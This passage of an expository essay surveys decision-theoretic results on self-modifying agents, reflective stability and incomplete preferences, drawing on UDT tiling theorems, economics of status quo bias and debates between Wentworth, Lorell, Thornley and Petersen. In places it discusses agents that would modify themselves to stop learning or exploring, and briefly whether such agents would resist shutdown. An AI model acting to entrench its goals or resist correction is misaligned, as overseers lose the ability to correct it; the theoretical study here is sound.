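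Given these assumptions, every policy that a realistic agent switches to will still be optimal by the original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that there is an optimal policy that does not modify itself. The same is true of ignorant agents, because a tie-breaking rule is enough to stop an indifferent agent from modifying itself. The newer result covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It still allows harmless modifications, such as one that speeds up the agent's calculations, and it applies only to situations that the agent actually reaches.

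Suppose a new policy would act suboptimally after some perception the agent thinks possible. The original policy does at least as well after every perception and better after that one, so its expected utility is higher and the agent won't switch. This argument relies on the original policy being at least as good as every alternative. A policy with the highest expected utility meets that condition, but one that is merely undominated may not, because the agent may not rank it against some alternatives.

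An agent that keeps its utility function may still lose other properties a designer might want. If a realistic agent's utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. Continued learning is therefore not a reflectively stable property, even though having a particular utility function is.

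### Policies with the same effect

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent would want to modify itself at all. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to make any of a given range of modifications to the other. The two can be the same agent at different times.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Suppose Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying can now only lose it money. Before the toss, though, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the agent would have liked to bind itself to pay. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best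 before the toss, so it doesn't need to bind itself.

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent could make. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond to certain other observations in certain ways. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

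The effective policy of π, written eff(π), produces the same outward behavior as π without self-modification. To find it, we replace each self-modifying action with its lookalike and write into the policy the actions that the modification would have forced, repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself on Monday so that it will turn left on Tuesday, and to turn right on Tuesday if it hasn't rewired itself. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself on Monday and turn left on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends in exactly one policy. This assumption rules out endless loops of modification.

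The next assumption is Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Without some assumption of this kind, the environment could punish agents for staying as they are. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python.

Their first theorem is that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 (the version that chooses a whole policy at once) does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. To prove it, let π be any self-modifying policy and π′ = eff(π).

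1. π′ contains no self-modifying actions, so finding its effective policy changes nothing: eff(π′) = π′ = eff(π).
2. Since π and π′ have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness.
3. For any self-modifying policy there is therefore a non-modifying one that is exactly as good. So no self-modifying policy is strictly better than all the non-modifying ones.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent won't modify itself. If turning left on Tuesday is worth 10 and turning right is worth 4, the robot can get 10 either by rewiring itself to turn left or by pretending to rewire itself and turning left anyway, and UDT 1.1 may choose either.

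### The same result for choice functions

Demski and colleagues prove this only for agents that maximize expected utility. A similar result, which is not in their paper, holds for any agent with a choice function. Let Π be the menu of all policies, and let C(Π) be the set of policies the agent may choose. Instead of Policy Fairness, assume that if two policies have the same effective policy, either both are in C(Π) or neither is.

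Suppose a self-modifying policy π is in C(Π). The menu Π contains every policy, so it also contains π's effective policy, eff(π), which is non-modifying. Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, eff(π) is in C(Π) too. A choice function always returns at least one option, so the agent may always choose some non-modifying policy.

This argument doesn't use a ranking, transitivity or property α. The flood planner meets the new condition if the homes and hectares it expects depend only on its effective behavior. Erna meets it if she treats real and pretended rewiring alike. If a program may refuse everything on the menu, the part about twins still holds, but the program may not accept any policy. A program that accepts only code identical to its own can violate the condition, because two programs that behave alike can have different code.

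The result rules out little because it assumes so little. Even an agent that always chose the policy with the lowest expected utility would satisfy it. The condition also lets the agent choose π if and only if it may choose eff(π), so it can show that the agent may leave itself unmodified, but not that it must.

The result also does not show that the agent's goals will survive. Suppose one of Gandhi's policies is to take the pill, which will force him to kill people. The effective policy is to pretend to take the pill and kill them anyway. We can conclude only that if Gandhi may do the first, he may do the second. He does neither because of how he rates the killings, and the argument does not use that rating.

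Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with their theorem for a different reason. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so it doesn't really have a separate decision to trust. They also think it's infeasible to build a powerful agent that works out every response in advance. They want results that meet what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, under which an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

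### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, comes closer to this. It considers each observation separately and picks the action with the highest expected utility, while remaining uncertain about what it would do after other observations, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, though it is told which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it presses red on the other try, then pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although pressing green both times would have been better. It would want to press green if it could also force itself to press green on the other try.

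The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π\*, then each of its actions, judged separately, is at least as good as the action π\* takes after the same observation. Given Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

Suppose that after some observation, π\* takes a self-modifying action that is strictly better than every ordinary one. By Policy Fairness, eff(π\*) is exactly as good as π\*. By Policy Coordination, the ordinary action that eff(π\*) takes after that observation is then at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the supposition.

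These steps compare options but never add or average their values, so they also work for a partial order, as long as "at least as good" is transitive. But the conclusion guarantees less without a complete ranking. If a utility maximizer doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, then its best ordinary action is at least as good as modifying itself. The flood planner might be unable to rank a self-modifying action against any ordinary one, take it, and end up with a very different mix of homes and wetland.

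We can't state Policy Coordination for Erna, because she has no ranking. We could instead require that every action in a permitted policy also be permitted when judged on its own, but this assumes most of what we wanted to prove. Demski and colleagues similarly object that, in their own version, the agent's trust in itself comes from an assumption that it believes its decisions are good, not from how it makes them.

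### The step that needs a number

In the third theorem, UDT 1.0 reasons about its own decision procedure. Demski and colleagues now assume that a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and that the response it forces is not itself self-modifying. Let m be such an action, m̂ its lookalike, and f the response it forces. V(a) is the expected utility of taking action a now, and V(a, b) is the expected utility of taking a now and responding to the other observation with b.

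The proof also uses two responses that the agent can describe without knowing what they are. J is the response in the best pair of actions, and D is the response that the agent's own rule will pick. In the table, "max" means the highest value over all ordinary actions a and, where b appears, all responses b. The proof shows that V(m) is no greater than max V(a), the value of the best ordinary action.

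| Step | Why it holds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| V(m) = V(m̂, f) | Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying is worth the same as pretending to modify and then responding with f | Equal treatment of two equivalent options |
| ≤ max V(a, f) | m̂ is one of the ordinary actions | A partial order |
| ≤ max V(a, b) | f is one of the possible responses | A partial order |
| ≤ max V(a, J) | Faith in Joint Argmax | A highest value that the agent can estimate |
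| = max V(a, D) | Action Coordination: the agent is certain that J and D are the same | A rule that picks a single response |
| = max V(a) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow its rule | Knowledge of its own rule |

A partial order may have no single maximum, but it can still support the second and third steps. On a finite menu, every option has some undominated option that is at least as good, and these steps can use that option in place of the maximum.

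The fourth step is harder to replace. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to expect that J, whatever it is, will be worth at least as much as the best pair the agent could have specified in advance. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

Suppose the robot values turning left on Tuesday at 10 and turning right at 4, and on Monday it thinks Tuesday's calculation is equally likely to pick either turn. Leaving the decision until Tuesday is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Rewiring itself to turn left is worth 10, so it prefers to rewire itself.

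The working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* points out that the proof uses this assumption only once. If the agent's estimate falls short of the best value by some amount, self-modification can beat the best ordinary action by at most that amount, which is 3 for the robot. The note also gives conditions under which a learning agent's average shortfall tends to zero. This makes the assumption more realistic, but the relaxed version still requires numerical utilities, because a shortfall is a difference between two expected utilities.

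The corresponding assumption is false for the flood planner, even if the planner foresees its later choice perfectly. It would have to assume that whatever it picks later will be at least as good as anything it could force now. But it could force Q now and might later pick P, which it doesn't consider at least as good as Q.

We might assume only that the planner won't strictly prefer anything it could force now to what it will pick later. But the proof chains several comparisons, and "not strictly preferred" isn't transitive. For example, the planner doesn't prefer Q+ (Q with two more hectares) to P, or P to Q, but it does prefer Q+ to Q.

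The fifth step has another problem if the planner's rule permits both P and Q, because "the response that the rule will pick" then doesn't describe a single response. The planner would also need beliefs about how it will choose between P and Q, for instance by tossing a coin.

Demski and colleagues admit that they severely limit self-modification and that their proof requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. They use probabilities partly because Löb's theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, obstructs similar results for agents that rely on proof. A replacement without probabilities or utilities might bring back that obstacle.

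### Modifications that might not work

In "Understanding Trust", self-modifying actions are a separate class whose effects are known and which always work. Demski's follow-up, "Communication & Trust" (2025), drops this separation and gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In 2025 notes for the paper, Demski traces the paper to a conversation with Scott Garrabrant about adding "communication" between instances of UDT. Demski regards the result as an incremental improvement.

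Uncertain effects make the problem more realistic, but they make it harder to do without utilities. Suppose the robot's rewiring works 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot turns right. The policy is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, which a utility maximizer can compare with the 10 it would get by turning left without rewiring. The argument for choice functions relied on a policy that has the same effect as the rewiring and assigns one definite action to each observation. No such policy exists when the rewiring is unreliable, so the argument no longer applies unless the menu also includes policies that randomize.

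### What a replacement for utility would have to supply

To do the work that expected utility does in these proofs, a replacement would need:

- **A standard for judging successors.** The agent must apply its present standard to outcomes that we fix in advance, and treat designs alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect those outcomes.
- **A rule for unranked successors.** Otherwise the planner can give up its concern for wetlands without ever preferring to.
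- **A link between whole policies and single choices.** Choices that the agent may make one at a time must not add up to a policy that it would reject in advance, as they did with the wet and dry winters.
- **A comparison that survives chaining.** If one step shows that B is acceptable compared with A, and the next that C is acceptable compared with B, then C must be acceptable compared with A.
- **A way to evaluate choices not yet made.** The agent has to judge "whatever I pick later" without knowing what that will be, even when its rule permits several options.
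- **A way to judge gambles.** A modification may fail or have side effects, so the agent must be able to compare uncertain results as well as definite ones.

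## Can stability mean that the agent does not reject its present design?

An agent with gaps in its ranking often can't show that its present design is better than the alternatives, but it can still check whether any alternative is better. Under the *non-rejection* definition, a design d is stable on a menu M if d strictly prefers no design in M to itself.

Suppose the flood planner has four possible designs and scores each one on the homes it would protect and the wetland it would preserve. As before, it prefers one design to another only if the first is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. For now, suppose all four designs use this standard and differ only in how well they protect homes and preserve wetland.

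| Design | Homes | Wetland | Designs it strictly prefers to itself | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | C | No |
| B | 5 | 1 | None | Yes |
| C | 4 | 4 | None | Yes |
| D | 1 | 5 | None | Yes |

Only A is unstable, because C beats it on both measures. B protects more homes than C but preserves less wetland, and D does the reverse, so the planner can't rank either of them against C. The definition therefore rules out one design on this menu and accepts the other three. Those three all have gaps in their rankings, so the definition doesn't amount to requiring a complete ranking.

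### When an agent may keep a design it rejects

If an agent may choose any undominated option and no others, it does not reject its present design d exactly when d is among its permitted choices, that is, when d ∈ C_d(M). The flood planner chooses this way, so C_d(M) contains B, C and D whichever design it has now.

With other ways of choosing, an agent can meet either condition without meeting the other. The earlier satisficer is allowed to keep its present design even though a maximizer is available. It fails non-rejection, however, because it ranks designs by expected utility and so prefers the maximizer. Now suppose the planner must settle every unranked choice by adding the two scores, although it doesn't think a higher total is better. It must then choose C, with a total of 8, over B, with a total of 6. If its present design is B, it passes non-rejection but is not allowed to keep that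 design.

Because an agent like Erna has no ranking, we first have to define "strictly prefers". One option is to say that she strictly prefers x to y if she would take only x when offered just those two. By that definition, she strictly prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, but she takes the apple when there is also an orange. If the apple were a design, it would fail non-rejection on a menu from which she would choose it. For agents like her, d ∈ C_d(M) is therefore the better guide to what will happen.

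A real agent's choices can show whether it chooses undominated options. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) develops tests that work even when we see only some of the choices a person would make from a menu. It uses them to compare complete and incomplete preferences as explanations of the choices in three earlier experiments.

### Why there is always a stable design

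A finite menu always contains a stable design, provided that the designs' preferences for one another don't form a cycle. To find one:

1. Start with any design on the menu. If it is stable, stop.
2. If it isn't, it strictly prefers some other design to itself. Move to that design and check again.
3. Without cycles, this search never returns to a design it has left.
4. The menu is finite, so the search must stop, and it can only stop at a stable design.

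Starting from A, the search moves to C and stops. If all the designs share one partial order, there can't be a cycle, because by transitivity a cycle would make some design strictly better than itself. The menu also has to be finite, because the search might never end if every design had a slightly faster version.

The proof also works for designs with different standards, but these can form cycles. Suppose the menu contains only B, which cares only about wetland, and D, which cares only about homes. Each would rather be the other, because B preserves little wetland and D protects few homes. So no design on this menu meets the definition of stability.

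### Asking for more than non-rejection

We could instead require the present design to be at least as good as every rival. This adds nothing for an agent with a complete ranking, because any option that isn't strictly worse is at least as good. But for the flood planner, it rules out every design on the menu. C fails because it protects fewer homes than B, and the other designs fail because none of them is at least as good as C. If we removed B and D, C would meet the requirement.

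Economists call an option *maximal* if no other option is better, and *greatest* if it is at least as good as every other option. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, note that many people find theories of choice based on either too demanding. They instead study the requirement that the chosen option be at least as good as some reference option, such as the status quo.

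If the reference option is the agent's present design, we can't use this requirement to test whether that design is stable, because every design is at least as good as itself. The requirement still limits which designs the agent may adopt next. A planner with design A may keep it or switch to C, but a planner with design B may only keep B.

### Two rules for changing

An agent that does not reject its present design may still change it. C is stable, but a planner with design C has no objection to becoming B. Whether it does depends on its rule for changing. Under a *strict* rule, the agent changes only to a design it strictly prefers to its present one. Under a *permissive* rule, it may change to any design that isn't strictly worse.

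The permissive rule lets the planner switch from C to B, and then from B to A, because the planner can't rank either pair. Its scores fall from 4 and 4 to 3 and 3. If it would pay a small amount for a clear improvement, it would then pay to switch from A back to C, and could repeat the cycle.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe the same loop with goods in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Their agent can't rank two goods but would pay ten cents to improve the second. It swaps the first good for the second, pays for the improvement, and swaps back, ending with its original good and ten cents less. They suggest the agent might protect itself by sticking to plans or by considering its earlier choices, but they leave the problem for others to solve.

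The strict rule, which resembles Hibbard's condition that a self-modification must strictly increase value, prevents the loop at the first step. Each change now improves on the previous design, so by transitivity any series of changes ends in a better design than the first. The search in the existence proof now also describes what the agent does. It moves to better designs until it reaches a stable one, and stays there.

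In the introduction to *Economics without Preferences*, the economist Michael Mandler argues that incomplete preferences don't harm an agent if it refuses every swap it can't rank and accepts every strict improvement. On his account, such an agent never ends up with something worse than another trading strategy would have given it.

If the offers come in a fixed order that doesn't depend on what the agent accepts, the agent can't finish with a design strictly worse than one it turned down. Suppose it did. Every change it made after the refusal was an improvement, so its final design is at least as good as the one it had when it refused. The design it turned down was therefore better than the one it had at the time, so the strict rule would have made it accept, which contradicts the refusal.

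For a self-modifying agent, however, the available designs may depend on the present one. Suppose a fifth design, E, scores 6 for homes and 2 for wetland, and only a planner with design A knows how to build it. A planner with design B won't switch to A, because it can't rank the two. If it did switch, it wouldn't build E, because it can't rank A and E either. Yet going from B to A to E would improve both scores. The strict rule protects the agent from losses but can make it miss gains, which gives it some reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

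### What economists say about the status quo

People tend to keep what they have, even when they would have chosen something else starting from scratch. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, writes that behavioral economists usually explain this by letting a person's preferences change with what the person owns. The same person with different possessions then counts as several agents, and we can no longer judge whether a decision made that person better or worse off. Fixed, incomplete preferences can explain the same behavior.

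If each design came with a preference for itself, as in the first explanation, every design would be stable and a theory of self-modification would be trivial. On Mandler's explanation, the planner judges every design by the same two measures, whichever design it currently has. It keeps B if it starts with B and C if it starts with C, but it gives up A if it starts with A.

The strict rule goes back to Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which dropped the assumption of complete preferences and added an "inertia assumption" that the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. Bewley wanted to formalize Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where we know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where we don't. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) explains that such an agent considers a range of probabilities and prefers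 one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them.

Suppose the planner can rewrite itself for wet winters or for dry ones. Each specialist design is worth 10 in the winter it suits and 4 in the other. The present design is worth 6.5 in both. The planner thinks the chance of a wet winter is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If the chance is 0.3, the wet-winter design has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

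| | Value if the chance of a wet winter is 0.3 | Value if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Present design | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Wet-winter design | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Dry-winter design | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Coin toss between the two specialists | 7 | 7 |

Expected value changes at a steady rate across the range, so we need only compare the designs at its two ends, just as we compared their scores for homes and wetland. Neither specialist is better than the present design at both ends, so the planner keeps its present design. But tossing a coin to choose between the specialists is better at both. The present design is therefore stable unless the menu also lets the planner choose between designs at random.

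This kind of stability can also disappear as the agent learns, because it can depend on the agent's ignorance. If the planner finds out that the chance of a wet winter is at least 0.5, the wet-winter design is worth at least 7, and the planner will switch.

*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* points out that Bewley's assumption also gives no guidance when several alternatives are better than the status quo. Suppose a planner with design A could become either C or a new design, F, which scores 6 for homes and 3 for wetland. Both are better than A, but the planner can't rank them against each other.

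*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) proposes a theory that covers such cases. Under one of its axioms, if an agent may choose y from a menu when its status quo is x, then it must choose only y from the same menu when y is the status quo. Applied to designs, this means that any successor the agent may choose will keep its own design if it faces that menu again. The agent therefore rewrites itself at most once per menu.

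Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, showed what this kind of bias amounts to when there are finitely many options. They combined a slightly strengthened version of the axiom with two others. One is the weak axiom of revealed preference, applied only to menus with the same status quo. The other makes a sufficiently bad status quo irrelevant to the choice. An agent satisfies all three exactly when it chooses as if in two steps:

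1. Score every option on several criteria, and discard any option that is worse than the status quo on at least one of them.
2. Choose whichever remaining option has the highest total score.

If the criteria are homes and wetland, a planner with design A chooses F over C, because F totals 9 and C totals 8. On the original menu, a planner with design B stays as it is, because every alternative protects fewer homes.

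The weak axiom made an earlier definition collapse, and a small part of that problem remains here. If this agent had no status quo, it would choose the option with the highest total, so it does have a complete ranking. A planner with design B would have chosen C if it had started from scratch. But a self-modifying agent always has a present design, so it uses its complete ranking only to choose among improvements.

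The axioms allow stability to be vacuous. An agent that never changes, however good the alternatives, satisfies all of them, so every design is stable for it. Masatlioglu and Ok give this agent as their example of extreme status quo bias.

Their 2013 paper also has a weaker axiom, which applies only to pairs of options and allows an agent to keep changing. For example, suppose an agent will rewrite at most 10% of its code at a time and picks the most useful design within that limit. Its successor can then rewrite another 10% and reach a design that the original agent would have ruled out as too different. The agent can't go from design A to C to B and back to A, because no step may lower its underlying utility, but many small steps can still take it very far from its original design.

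### How many designs pass?

Three of the planner's four designs were stable, so non-rejection may be too easy to satisfy. To check this more generally, suppose there are 1,000 designs with independent random scores for homes and wetland.

If the designs are listed in order of homes protected, starting with the most, a design is undominated only if it preserves more wetland than every design above it. The first design is always undominated. The second has a 1/2 chance of beating the one above it, the tenth has a 1/10 chance of beating all nine above it, and so on. The expected number of undominated designs is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* gives the same sum, a harmonic number.

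For n designs and k criteria, Bai, Devroye and colleagues (2005), in *Maxima in hypercubes*, give an exact formula that they credit to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel:

E = n/(k − 1)! × ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ (−log x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here x is the chance that a random rival beats a given design on every criterion, and (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that none of its n − 1 rivals does. The logarithm and the factorial together give the probability density of x.

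The table compares these results with those for a stronger requirement, that one design be at least as good as all the others. With two criteria, this requirement is met only if the best design for homes is also the best for wetland, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each additional criterion divides that chance by 1,000.

| Number of criteria | Expected number of undominated designs out of 1,000 | Chance that some design is at least as good as all the others |
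|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Certain |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | About 765 | 1 in 10²⁷ |

Non-rejection excludes at least 97% of the designs when there are two or three criteria, but less than a quarter when there are ten, by which point it is becoming vacuous. The stronger demand is nearly always impossible to meet with more than one criterion.

These figures assume that the scores are independent. If designs that protect more homes also tend to preserve more wetland, fewer designs will be undominated. If protecting more homes always means preserving less wetland, all 1,000 will be undominated. Flood defenses and wetlands often compete for the same land, so the real planner may be closer to the second case.

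### Looking beyond the next design

So far the agent has compared its present design only with the next one, but the next design may also change itself. Societies face the same problem when they reform their constitutions, because a reform can give power to people who will want further reforms. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin developed a general theory of such changes in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their approach, a state is stable if those able to change it don't want to move to any other stable state. For a self-modifying agent, it is the present design that can make the change.

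Take designs A, B and C with the same scores as before, but suppose that B and C now care only about homes. A still cares about both measures. We can work out which designs are stable by starting with the one that has no reason to change:

1. B protects 5 homes, more than either of the others, so it is stable.
2. C protects 4 homes and would rather be B, which is stable. C is therefore unstable.
3. A prefers C to itself, but C is unstable. The only other stable design is B, which A doesn't strictly prefer to itself. A is therefore stable.

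Under plain non-rejection, A would be unstable because C scores better on both measures. But if A became C, C would then become B, and the planner would end up with almost no wetland. Acemoglu and colleagues draw two general conclusions that fit this case. An arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups prefer are unstable, and people may resist a beneficial change because of the changes that would follow it.

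Foresight makes no difference if all the designs share one partial order and the menu is finite. Every dominated design is then worse than some undominated design, which is stable, so an agent with a dominated design has a stable one to move to. The farsighted definition and plain non-rejection therefore count the same designs as stable. On a finite menu, they can differ only when a successor might judge by another standard, which is also when goal preservation is at risk.

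Cycles are still a problem for the farsighted definition. When B and D each wanted to be the other, neither passed non-rejection. Under the farsighted definition, one is stable and the other isn't, but the definition doesn't determine which. If three designs form a cycle, each wanting to be only the next, there is no consistent way to classify them. If the first is stable, the third is unstable, so the second is stable, which makes the first unstable. Assuming that the first is unstable leads to a contradiction in the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues characterize stable states under an assumption that rules out cycles.

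The farsighted definition also requires more of the agent. A can apply non-rejection just by comparing scores, but to see that it should not become C, it has to predict that C would turn itself into B. The Vingean Principle was meant to let agents avoid this kind of prediction.

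## Would an agent with incomplete preferences choose to complete them?

The strict rule protected the flood planner from losses, but it could make the planner miss gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that these missed gains give a capable agent a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. If they are right, having gaps is not reflectively stable. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen think an agent can keep its gaps without losing anything.

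### A contract between homes and wetland

Wentworth and Lorell, developing a point of Nate Soares's, treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and can veto any change. The flood planner is then a committee of two, one member caring only about homes and the other only about wetland. The committee makes a change only if the change leaves neither member worse off and at least one better off, which is the same as the strict rule.

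Of the earlier outcomes, the planner can't rank P (50 homes, 30 hectares) against either Q (80 homes, 10 hectares) or Q+ (80 homes, 12 hectares). Suppose a project will leave the planner with Q (a 0.6 chance) or P (a 0.4 chance). If it gets Q, someone will offer to swap Q for P, which the homes member would veto. If it gets P, someone will offer to swap P for Q+, which the wetland member would veto.

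Before they know how the project will turn out, the members can do better by agreeing that the homes member will allow the first swap with probability 2/3 and the wetland member will always allow the second.

| | Chance of P | Chance of Q | Chance of Q+ | Average homes | Average hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto both swaps | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 68 | 18 |
| Follow the contract | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 68 | 18.8 |

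P is as likely as before, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, but much of the chance of Q has moved to Q+. Vetoing both swaps is therefore a dominated strategy by the planner's own standards. Wentworth's summary of the argument, in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, has the same structure. An agent commits to accepting two swaps it can't rank, with probabilities chosen so that together they amount to an improvement it can rank.

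The contract also makes the planner rank Q+ above P, a pair it couldn't rank before. Vetoing the first swap makes sense only if a hectare is worth at most 1.5 homes, since by vetoing it the planner gives up 20 hectares to save 30 homes. Vetoing the second makes sense only if a hectare is worth at least 30/18, or about 1.67 homes, so no single exchange rate fits both vetoes. The contract fits a rate of exactly 1.5, at which P and Q are each worth 95 homes and Q+ is worth 98. A planner with that rate may choose either P or Q but will always take Q+ over P.

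The same result holds for other numbers if the planner can randomize and compares plans by their averages. Every undominated plan then has the highest total at some exchange rate, so whichever one the planner picks, it will act for the length of that plan as if it had a complete ranking.

Before the project starts, a planner that vetoes changes one at a time would therefore prefer to rewrite itself to follow the contract. It fails non-rejection for much the same reason as the planner that faced wet and dry winters.

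One could deny that the contract is an improvement. If the project yields Q, the contract gives the planner P or Q, and if it yields P, the contract gives it Q+. Either way, the planner doesn't rank what it gets by vetoing below what the contract would have given it. A principle called Statewise Maximality therefore permits vetoing. A rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires the planner to prefer the contract because the contract gives better chances of the outcomes the planner prefers. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for Stochastic Dominance in cases like this one. The flood planner already accepts that principle because it compares averages, but an agent that followed only Statewise Maximality could decline the contract and keep its vetoes.

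### Is the veto to blame?

Thornley replies that the loss comes from vetoing swaps one at a time, which is only one, short-sighted way to act on incomplete preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley considers a case suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which the planner can keep Q+ or give it up for a choice between P and Q. It may give up Q+ and then take Q, ending up worse off after two unranked choices, as it could under the permissive rule.

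However, the planner does not have to take Q. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, a planner that gave up Q+ would take P.

This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. But an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X, because both Y and Z were worse.

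The policy prevents losses, but applied one choice at a time it doesn't secure the gain from the contract. A planner that has Q and refuses P has turned down only P, and it doesn't rank Q below P. To get the gain, it has to compare whole plans before the project starts, then pick one and stick to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and some consider it irrational because it makes an agent's preferences depend on the past. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that this hardly matters to someone building an artificial agent, who cares whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can.

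A resolute planner still behaves in some ways as if it had completed its preferences. In Chang's case, it may end up with Q+ or P but never with Q, just as an agent would if it ranked Q+ and P equally and both above Q. In the discussion under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley grants that we can always describe an agent that avoids dominated options as if its preferences were complete, but doubts that this would make it resist shutdown.

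### Petersen's rule

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a precise rule for an agent with incomplete preferences and proves what the rule achieves. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Petersen calls an agent with both properties *invulnerable*.

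The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) proposed for agents whose preferences may be neither complete nor transitive. The agent discards every option that it likes less than some other option, then discards any option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and so on. If its preferences are transitive, the later rounds discard nothing new. For the flood planner, Strong Maximality therefore means taking an undominated option.

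Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if:

- the plan satisfies Strong Maximality among the plans still available, and
- no other plan that satisfies it now was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

Suppose the planner has given up Q+ and must choose between P and Q. Both meet the first condition. But P was acceptable at the start and Q wasn't, so Q fails the second. The second condition only breaks ties between plans the agent already finds acceptable, so it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

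Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is consistent over time. A plan that it finds acceptable now will stay acceptable as it carries it out, and anything it finds acceptable later was part of a plan it found acceptable at the start. If it knows how its choices will unfold, it can reach any outcome that was undominated at the start, and no others. So in the flood example, the planner can't veto both swaps.

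Similar results hold when the agent is uncertain about what will happen. If it looks ahead afresh at each step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, an assumption that isn't needed if the agent works backward from its last choice to its first.

These theorems show that an agent can avoid dominated plans without first completing its preferences. They leave open whether following the rule gradually completes them, a process Petersen calls *trammelling*. Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent can foresee its choices or at least has beliefs about them. In Petersen's analogy, the agent is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose the hay arbitrarily.

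Unforeseen choices can make an agent act as if it had filled some of the gaps in its preferences. Suppose the planner thinks it is choosing between Q+ and P, takes P, and then discovers that it could swap P for Q. Under Petersen's extended rule, it keeps P because Q is worse than the Q+ it turned down. It will now reliably choose P over Q, although it can't rank them.

Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. If there are also no chance events, the agent's choice will always stay arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. Roughly, it may always choose the best outcome of any class.

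The flood planner's outcomes don't divide this way. An outcome with 50 homes and 10 hectares is worse than both P and Q, so it would have to be in the same class as each of them, but P and Q can't be in the same class. We therefore can't use the limit to determine how many of the planner's gaps would remain.

### Does the rule only move the completion to the start?

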